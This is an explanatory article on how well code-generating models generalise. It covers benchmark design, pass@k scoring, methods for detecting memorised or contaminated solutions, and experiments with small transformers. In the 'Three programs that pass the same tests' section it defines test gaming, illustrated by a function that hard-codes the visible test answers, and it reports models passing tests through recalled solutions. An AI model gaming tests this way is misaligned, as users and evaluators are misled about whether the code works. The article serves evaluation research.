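# How far code-generating models generalise, and how their robustness in rare cases is measured

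## What it means for a code model to generalise

Code-generating models are language models that write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language, or change existing programs on request. Developers train them on very large collections of code and text, and researchers measure them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. A model generalises to the extent that its success extends beyond the cases it was trained or graded on, to unfamiliar tasks, inputs that no test covered, and further attempts at the same task. A model with a high benchmark score can still fail in any of these ways, because the score shows only that certain programs passed certain tests on one occasion.

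### How a coding benchmark works

Each task in a coding benchmark consists of a description of what the code should do and a set of tests. Each test runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers used to grade a program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues objected to text matching in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because a great many differently written programs do the same thing. They also found that wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than right ones did.

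The HumanEval benchmark has the simplest setup, with 164 problems, each about a single Python function. The model receives the function's name, its inputs, a short description and often a few worked examples, then writes the rest. One problem is to sum all the odd numbers in even positions of a non-empty list, and it includes three example lists with their answers. Worked examples like these serve as visible tests, which the model can read or run while it works. Hidden tests, which the model never sees, are used only for grading. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 grading tests per problem.

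Real programming mostly means changing large bodies of existing code. To test models on this work, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and developers respond with proposed changes called pull requests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with suitable tests. For each task, the model gets the issue's text and the project as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code, and returns a patch, the set of changes to apply. The developers' own patches changed 33 lines on average.

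Two groups of tests grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to parts of the program that already worked. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks with a successful patch.

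OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test runs kernS on this expression and checks the answer. Reviewers rated the task as well specified and fairly tested. A correct fix will pass, but so would a patch that checked for this one expression and left the bug in place for all others.

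Tests can also reject correct code. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The grading test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks and discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. The filter was deliberately strict, since an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure in the field for some time.

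In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search program selected files for the model, which then wrote its patch in one step. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Current systems are coding agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model these tools and returns the results. An agent can run the project's existing tests, so those are visible to it, but the tests that came with the developers' fix stay hidden.

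The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. A resolve rate therefore measures the model and harness together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly argues that people evaluate agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

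### What coding agents can do in late 2026

Coding agents work, and they have improved quickly. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Agents can also build whole programs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on held-out tests. Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The original code is public,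 so the model may have seen it in training, but models also rebuilt several programs for which a screening test found no sign of memorisation.

Evaluators have trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

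Scores are lower on tasks that leave more requirements unstated. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the maker of the coding agent Devin, maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria for work on their own code. Some criteria cover requirements that are missing from the instructions but that a competent developer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in October. A solution earns partial credit across many criteria, and nothing if it misses an essential one, so these scores are not resolve rates. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers company code that is not on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1, running in the Claude Code harness, scored highest at 38.8%, but the figure is rough because there were only ten tasks.

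### Three programs that pass the same tests

A program can pass its tests and still have faults, as this invented task illustrates. The function `spread` must take a list of whole numbers and return the difference between the largest and the smallest, or 0 if the list is empty. Three visible tests check that `[3, 8]` gives 5, `[4, 4, 4]` gives 0, and `[10, 2, 7]` gives 8. All three programs below pass these tests.

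```python
def spread_lookup(xs):
    return {(3, 8): 5, (4, 4, 4): 0, (10, 2, 7): 8}[tuple(xs)]

def spread_rule(xs):
    return max(xs) - min(xs)

def spread_complete(xs):
    return max(xs) - min(xs) if xs else 0
```

`spread_lookup` is a table of the three test inputs with their answers, and it crashes on any other list. It is a minimal example of test gaming, which means getting tests to pass without doing what the specification asks. `spread_rule` computes the right answer for every list with at least one number, but it crashes on an empty list, which has no largest number. `spread_complete` is right for every list of whole numbers. It is the only one of the three that is a general procedure, which means a method that gives the right answer for every input the task allows.

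The specification determines which inputs a task allows. The HumanEval problem about odd numbers specifies a non-empty list, so a program that crashes on an empty list can still be fully correct. The description of `spread` doesn't include this restriction.

One hidden test with the list `[1, 9]` exposes the lookup table. Only a test with the empty list can distinguish `spread_rule` from `spread_complete`, no matter how many non-empty lists are tested. Adding tests therefore helps only when the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that can affect whether the program handles them correctly. A reader can verify a function this short by checking both branches, but that is rarely practical in a codebase of several hundred thousand lines.

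Whether code works on untested inputs is a question about the program, and it also arises in full-sized benchmarks. OpenAI had engineers review suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In tasks that made up 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose weak test coverage as the main fault, which means an incomplete fix can pass. The figure was 4.1% in a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision, so the size of the problem is uncertain even in this closely examined benchmark.

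### Whether success carries over to new tasks

Suppose a model writes `spread_complete`. The program is correct, but its text does not show how the model produced it. The model may have worked out the rule and the need to handle an empty list, or it may have reproduced a function from its training data. Testing whether the model's success carries over to new tasks requires other tasks, chosen to take into account what that data contains.

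A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and code it learned from, including how often each kind occurred. The code that Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, learned from was 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public projects. A task is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as the algorithm, the programming language, the length or the project. The respect has to be stated because a task can be familiar in one way and new in another. For example, writing `spread` in a rare language would be out of distribution in language, but the algorithm would be ordinary.

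Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving the problems and solutions before an exam to students, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid contamination, because they had found more than ten public projects with solutions to problems from a single programming-contest site. SWE-bench is more exposed because its tasks and solutions come from popular public projects.

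Even without contamination, a model's skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, from the programming-tools company JetBrains, describes an experiment on Django, a web framework that supplies almost half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers gave several models extra training on Django code, using one kind of task at a time: writing a function from its description, finishing a half-written function, or repairing a broken one. Each model improved markedly at the kind it was trained on, but the gains did not reliably extend to the other two, or to self-contained contest problems. Publicly available models that others had tuned for SWE-bench got worse on the Django tasks and the contest problems more often than they improved. The experiment concerns narrow extra training of openly available models, so it is weak evidence about the leading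 commercial models of late 2026, but it gives reason to doubt that a higher score on one kind of task means a general improvement, even within a single codebase.

A model can solve new tasks but write programs that fail on untested inputs, or the reverse. A model that recalls `spread_complete` from its training data produces a program that works on every input, but it may be unable to solve a task it has never seen. Another model may find a sound method for a new problem and write code that fails on an empty list.

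### Whether success recurs, and how pass@k counts attempts

A language model builds its output piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same request can yield `spread_complete` on one run and `spread_rule` on the next. Jarmak describes a reviewer who sees a finished change that passes all its tests but may not be able to tell from the record whether another run would have produced the same result.

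The usual way to score repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. One could estimate it by making k attempts and noting whether any passed, but the result would vary a good deal by luck. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the ways to pick k attempts from the n on record. The numerator counts the picks that consist entirely of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random pick contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For HumanEval the team used n = 200 and values of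 k up to 100.

Suppose a model writes `spread` ten times and two of the ten programs handle the empty list correctly. With n = 10 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.2. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible picks, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ from the observed success rate instead gives 0.67. This estimate is too low on average because it treats the five picks as if the same failed program could be picked more than once, which makes five failures more likely.

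Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a model that fails four times in five scores about 0.67 with five independent attempts. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. Pass@k suits a setting in which someone can check every attempt and keep a good one, but it is a poor guide to how often a user who gets a single answer will get a correct one.

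The HumanEval results show how much depends on that check. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, they solved 44.5% of the problems.

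## Detecting solutions that a model remembers

A program's text rarely shows whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Researchers therefore examine whether the model's success depends on when a task was published, what the model can recite, how closely its code matches a known solution, and what it does when the task changes slightly. Some of these methods work on any model, but others require access to the training data, which the developers of the leading models keep private.

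### Comparing older and newer tasks

A model cannot have memorised a task written after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If a model solves far more tasks from before its cutoff than from after it, contamination is a likely cause. The comparison needs only the tasks' publication dates, the cutoff and the model's answers, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

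Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* for this purpose, using dated problems from programming-contest sites. In their early results, a DeepSeek coding model's pass rate fell sharply on LeetCode problems published from September 2023, around the time of the model's release. Its scores on problems from the other sites stayed fairly steady from month to month. The model is long obsolete, but the drop is still a standard illustration of the method.

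Newer problems may simply be harder, and a second model can help check for this. Suppose model A solves 60% of the older problems and 35% of the newer ones, while model B, whose cutoff is later than both groups, solves 65% and 55%. Model B could have seen every problem, so its 10-point drop is a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty. That leaves 15 points of model A's drop unexplained. The estimate is rough because harder problems may lower a weaker model's score more, and older problems have had longer to accumulate copies and discussion online.

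The method can also miss contamination. Stated cutoffs are sometimes inaccurate, later stages of training can add more recent data, and a new contest problem may reuse an old idea. Fixed benchmarks eventually become too old for the comparison. The tasks in SWE-bench date from 2023 or earlier, so none are newer than the training cutoffs of current models.

### Asking a model to recite the solution

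A more direct approach is to ask a model for details of a solution that it could not work out from the prompt. OpenAI did this in its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released in August 2024. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the limits of the models or faults in the benchmark.

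The analysis began with an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that did not use a particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

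One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The tests for a SymPy task are too wide. The developers' change fixed three separate issues with one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

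The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that o3 had already had trouble solving, so it overstates the fault rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

Faulty tests of this kind can also show that a model remembers a solution, because a model that meets a requirement it was never given must have got the information elsewhere. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. Django added this parameter in version 4.1, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning named it and dated it to around version 4.1 or 4.2.

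To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and reference patch (the developers' own fix). Over 15 turns, it could change its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI then manually reviewed the examples it published.

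All three models recalled details of at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It reproduced details of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Nothing in the prompt could have supplied these.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a Django task's title, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. It put them in a different place, however. The developers' check comes after a step that looks for the username under another name, while GPT-5.2's comes before that step and would make it useless.
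- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the identifier of a task from the astronomy library Astropy and a short account of the change. It named the right file and method, and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The developers' fix deleted this code, so it was already in the public project before the fix. The quotation proves that the model had memorised Astropy's source, but is weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution.

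A recitation test can wrongly flag a model that guesses a short, obvious fix or picks up the answer from the questioner. It can also miss a solution that the model fails to recite but that still influences the code it writes. OpenAI excluded reasoning models from its three target models and acknowledged that the targets probably differed in ability. It did not report how many tasks each model recalled. Its probe therefore shows that models from different developers recall solutions, but not how much this raises their scores.

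In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. The gap is consistent with contamination, but it could also arise because SWE-bench uses popular projects, and a model may know how their files are organised without having seen the particular fixes.

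OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, arguing that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. The published examples do not depend on OpenAI's motives, and they include one of its own models.

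OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. With the same probe, it found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete patch. Despite the lower contamination, OpenAI later found many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too. For future benchmarks, it favoured privately written tasks. It also advised password protection for public ones, and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data.

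### Measuring how much text matches

Researchers can compare the code that a model writes during a normal test with the known solution, instead of asking the model to recite it. This requires the original code but not the model's training data. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 186 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. Each task is based on a public GitHub project. The agents had no internet access, so they could not download the original.

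The researchers split each file into tokens, the names, symbols and other units that make up code. They then took every run of 12 consecutive tokens, called a 12-gram. If G is the collection of 12-grams in the model's code and R the collection in the original, the measure is

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

which is the share of the model's 12-grams that also occur in the original. Repeated 12-grams count as many times as they occur in both collections.

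Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most overlap, each with containment above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks. Two other models exceeded 50% on a few tasks, and the remaining eight never did. The table below includes GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. The last column gives the resolve rate on tasks with more than 50% containment minus the rate on the other tasks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Difference in resolve rate |
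|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | none to compare |

High overlap did not ensure success, but the data do not rule out a modest benefit from it. Each high-overlap group had only 24 to 30 tasks, so chance alone could produce differences as large as those observed. GPT-5.6 Sol had little matching text but scored within a few points of the best models.

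The formula helps explain why copying does not guarantee a pass. It divides by the amount of code the model wrote, so a model that reproduced one file perfectly and omitted the rest of the program would score 100% for copying. But a task in *E2E-SWE* counts as solved only if every hidden test passes, and Ding and colleagues found that models generally wrote much less code than the original programs contained.

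Text overlap can overstate recall when two programs share passages that many programmers write the same way. It can also miss recall entirely. Changing one token alters up to 12 of the overlapping 12-token runs, so if a model renamed a variable that appeared in every run, containment would fall to zero, although the program would work exactly as before.

### Finding the same logic in different code

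*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares programs by what they do, to detect remembered solutions even when little of their text matches the training data. It defines functional memorisation as reproducing the logic of a function from the training data in substantially different code. A model could also arrive at the same logic through general skill, so the method needs both a target model that was trained on the function and a reference model that was not.

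The researchers give both models the opening line of the function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the description of what the function does. Each model completes the function. A coding agent then designs about ten varied inputs from the original function alone and runs all three versions on them. It compares returned values, error messages, changes to data and other visible effects. Functional similarity is the share of inputs on which a model's version behaves exactly like the original. A function counts as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

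1. The target's version has a functional similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.
2. The text of the target's version has a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU measures shared runs of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The reference's version has a functional similarity below 0.8.

One function in the study decides whether a driver gets a speeding ticket. It returns 0 for no ticket at speeds up to 60, 1 for a small ticket at speeds up to 80, and 2 for a big ticket above that. On the driver's birthday, both limits rise by 5. The reference model, an earlier version of the open model OLMo-3-32B, wrote a function that never gives a ticket on a birthday and otherwise returns amounts in dollars. A few inputs, chosen here for illustration, show the difference:

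| Speed | Birthday | Original function | Reference model's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | no | 1 | 50 |
| 82 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 82 | no | 2 | 100 |

The reference agrees with the original on two of these five inputs, and its score in the study was 0.30. The target, a later version of the same model that had trained on the function, scored 1.00. Its solution stored the limits in lists, whereas the original computed them from a base speed and a birthday allowance, and its BLEU score was only 0.34. The example therefore meets all three conditions. A competent programmer could not have inferred the limits of 60 and 80 or the allowance of 5 from a function name and two inputs.

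This rule also appears in a beginners' exercise on the practice site CodingBat, so the target's training data probably contained many versions of it. This fits the wider results for Python. Functions that the target reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with the same meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions that it did not reproduce in either way.

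Meeus and colleagues tested four open models on functions in five programming languages. They selected functions with specific internal logic, such as business rules, because copying these would matter most to the owners. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the originals.

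These percentages cannot be used to estimate how much of a benchmark score comes from recall, since the functions were neither benchmark tasks nor a random sample of code. The comparison between models is also imperfect because the target had much more training than the reference, beyond the functions under study, and may have reproduced some of them through better general skill. Withholding the description only reduces this problem.

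The test can also be too strict. In one case the target copied a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced a secret access key with a variable. Its functional similarity was 0 because no request matched exactly.

Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so the researchers also tried asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. But true matches made up only about 2% of that sample, so roughly four in ten of the judge's flags would be false. The method also requires a suitable reference model and knowledge of what each model was trained on, and outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models.

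### Measuring sensitivity to small changes

Researchers without access to training data can change a task and see whether the model adapts. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) change one element of the reference solution so that the correct answer is different, then write a new task description to match. For `spread`, the new task might ask for the sum of the largest and smallest numbers instead of their difference. A model that still subtracts them has followed the familiar solution rather than the new description.

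Their measure, which an earlier version of the work called the Memorization Risk Index, is now the Harmful Memorization Index, or HMI. It combines the drop in accuracy with the similarity between the model's answers to the changed tasks and the original solutions:

relative drop = max(0, 1 − accuracy on changed tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

HMI = average similarity × relative drop

Similarity is the mean of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the code's text and one for its syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program fit together. Suppose a model solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the changed ones, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.6. The relative drop is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, and the HMI is the similarity multiplied by this drop, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

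Multiplying the two quantities gives a high score only when both are high. But the changed solution differs from the original in just one element, such as a single symbol in the sum version of `spread_complete`, so even a correct answer is usually similar to the original. The basic index also averages similarity over all the changed tasks, including those the model solved. A second version considers only tasks whose original form the model solved, and counts similarity only where the model failed the changed form.

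Zhang and colleagues applied the index to two sets of tasks, MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. For the general Qwen-2.5 models, the index on MBPP+ fell from 0.072 for the smallest model to zero for the largest, but on BigCodeBench it stayed well above zero. Extra training on worked solutions improved accuracy on the original tasks but could substantially raise the index on tasks held out from that training. The researchers state that the index does not establish whether a task was in the training data. A model may fail a changed task because it misread the new description or because the new task is harder. Four programmers judged the original and changed tasks similar in difficulty for 91% of the pairs in MBPP+ and 79% in BigCodeBench.

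A related method leaves the correct answer unchanged and makes the input less familiar. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, call the benefit that a model gets from having seen a task its memorisation advantage, sometimes confused with membership advantage. They cannot measure it directly without the training data, so they estimate it from how abruptly performance falls as the input changes. For tasks described in words, they reword the description more and more heavily. For tasks that supply code, they rename more and more variables. They average several answers at each level and compute

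sensitivity = the largest drop in average performance between one level and the next

Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 at successive levels. Its sensitivity is 0.5, the largest drop between one level and the next, which occurs from the third to the fourth. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has a sensitivity of only 0.1. The reasoning is that a model relying on a memorised solution fails suddenly once the input no longer resembles the stored one, while the performance of a model with general understanding declines gradually.

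Djiré and colleagues tested 8 open models on 19 datasets. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data are known to have included APPS, so its high score there supports the method. The training data also included the CodeContest benchmark, but StarCoder's sensitivity there did not stand out in the same way, so a low score cannot rule out exposure.

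The study's most surprising results were for two datasets that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a popular collection of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model. These low scores could mean that the models had learned general patterns instead of specific answers. But the study's researchers also suggest that a model may have seen heavily copied examples so often that it recognises them despite small changes. Sensitivity can also be low because a model performs poorly on the original inputs and has little room to get worse. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since it can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorisation.

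### Why recall and general skill coexist

A model can have both recall and general skill, because storing particular passages and learning the patterns behind them can each help it predict its training data. A model may have stored the text of `spread_complete` and still be able to adapt it when a user asks for the sum. Djiré and colleagues therefore describe memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum.

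Larger Qwen-2.5 models often gave answers to changed tasks that were as close to the original solutions as those of smaller models, or closer, but they were generally better at making the necessary change. They were reusing familiar code more successfully, although judged by similarity alone, they would have seemed to rely more on memory.

A model trained on dozens of differently written programs that contain the speeding rule may also store the rule itself instead of any one text. It can then write the rule in a new form, as the target model did, although it still could not have derived the numbers. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a study of how language models learn facts, similarly argues that memorised material can support generalisation and be used for new purposes.

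A model may remember only part of a task's solution. GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered the name `edit_only`, but it still had to fit the parameter into Django's code and pass every test. A model that recalled something about a task might therefore still have been able to solve a fairer version. To measure how much the recall helped, researchers would need an otherwise identical model that had never seen the task, and only someone who controls the training data can produce one.

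## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

To measure how far a test task lies from a model's training data, a researcher has to compare the task with every training example and find the nearest one. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models. Publication dates are a poor substitute because a new problem can reuse an old idea. For example, a new contest problem might ask for the difference between the highest and lowest temperatures in a list, which `spread_complete` already computes.

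Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know every example, so they can compute the distance from any test task to the training data. They can also train otherwise identical models on different data and see what changes. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, but are much smaller than commercial models and learn only one narrow kind of task.

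### A complete collection of small programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built such an experiment using arithmetic programs. Each program takes one number, x, and applies up to six operators to it. The grammar, the set of rules for forming programs, allows the four basic operations, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. It has no written constants, but programs can produce some, such as 0 from x − x and 1 from exp(x − x). The researchers generated every program within these limits, discarded those that gave too few valid numbers, and kept about 7 million.

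Many of these programs do the same thing. For example, x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x both compute 2x². To find such cases, the researchers ran every program on 10,000 inputs between −10 and 10 and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. For the main experiment, they kept all the differently written programs in each group.

The model receives 1,000 inputs to a program, along with their outputs, and writes its own version of the program. This counts as correct only if it reproduces all 1,000 outputs.

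Voigt and colleagues describe each program with two lists of 32 numbers, one for its behaviour and one for its structure. The distance between two programs is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists:

distance(p, q) = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p₃₂ − q₃₂)²)

For **semantic distance**, the lists describe each program's behaviour. The researchers run each program on evenly spaced inputs, subtract the average output, divide by the standard deviation and compress the result to 32 numbers. Because of the rescaling, this distance compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their size, so the programs x and x + x are at distance zero even though the second gives twice the output.

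For **syntactic distance**, the lists describe each program's structure. The researchers split the program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, count how often each occurs, and compress the counts. On this measure, x × exp(x) and x / exp(x) are close because only one operator differs, even though their curves are very different.

### Changed frequencies and unfamiliar kinds of program

These distances let the researchers test two kinds of generalisation separately. Density generalisation is success on kinds of program that appear in the training data but with different frequencies from those in the test. Support generalisation is success on kinds of program that are absent from the training data.

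The density generalisation experiment used three training sets of a million programs, each with its own test set of 1,000 unseen programs. The semantic set is weighted towards programs with unusual behaviour, and the syntactic set towards programs with unusual structures. In both, a program's chance of selection is proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. The diverse set draws evenly on groups of programs that behave alike, and includes different ways of writing them. The table gives pass@1 for a model trained on each set.

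| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues report that diverse training raises out-of-distribution pass@1 from about 10% to 19%, compared with semantic training. The fairest comparison is on the syntactic test, which matches neither model's training set. The semantic model scored 10.6% on it and the diverse model scored 19.5%. The diverse model had a smaller advantage over the syntactic model, scoring 18.9% against 13.2% on the semantic test. Diverse training also has a drawback, since the semantic model did far better on its own kind of test than the diverse model did on any test.

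To test support generalisation, the researchers found the central point of all the programs and chose a radius around it that included 80% of them. They trained a model on some of the programs inside the radius, then tested it on others inside and on the 20% outside. They did this once with each distance measure.

Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference to pass@1, which was 13.1% both inside and outside the radius. Unfamiliar structure lowered it from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside. The paper describes this as a drop of over 30%, a relative figure equal to 5.8 percentage points. Allowing ten attempts per task raised both rates but left most of the relative gap, with pass@10 at 41.6% inside and 30.5% outside.

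The two models were about equally successful outside their radius, so the contrast comes from their performance inside it. The density results suggest that programs outside the syntactic radius are not inherently harder, because the diverse model did as well on the syntactic test, which has many unusual structures, as on the other tests.

A stricter version of the experiment kept only the shortest program for each behaviour in the training set. The best pass@1 fell from about 30% to 2.4%. Voigt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had relied heavily on seeing the same function written in several ways. But the training set also shrank from a million programs to 100,000, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

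Larger models did better, but the gains were log-linear, so each equal gain in pass@1 required multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If ten times the computing power raised pass@1 from 10% to 14%, for instance, reaching 18% would take another tenfold increase. The gap for unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. These models had only two to eight layers, and the longest training run took a day on one graphics processor, so a trend over this narrow range is weak evidence about much larger models.

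When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training data, the programs that the models solved were closer on average to a training example than those they failed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models work by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", interpolating between known examples instead of composing solutions from first principles. The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that had learned to compose operators and was less reliable with unusual combinations.

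### New maps and longer routes

Novelty in length is easier to measure than novelty in structure. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. Each model receives the names of two locations and must write the moves between them (north, south, east or west) without intermediate reasoning.

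The model first learned the layout of all the maps from 10 million long random walks. After this, every route it wrote was possible, but none was the shortest. It then trained on shortest routes of up to 20 steps, all from a single map of 2,000 locations.

On other maps, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, provided the route was no longer than those in training. It had learned the layout of these maps from random walks, but its training data contained no shortest routes on them. The researchers also trained a small network to estimate the remaining distance to the goal from the model's internal state. On a map that was not used to train this network, it chose the correct one of ten distance bands up to 86% of the time. The model therefore seems to represent this distance in a way that carries over between maps.

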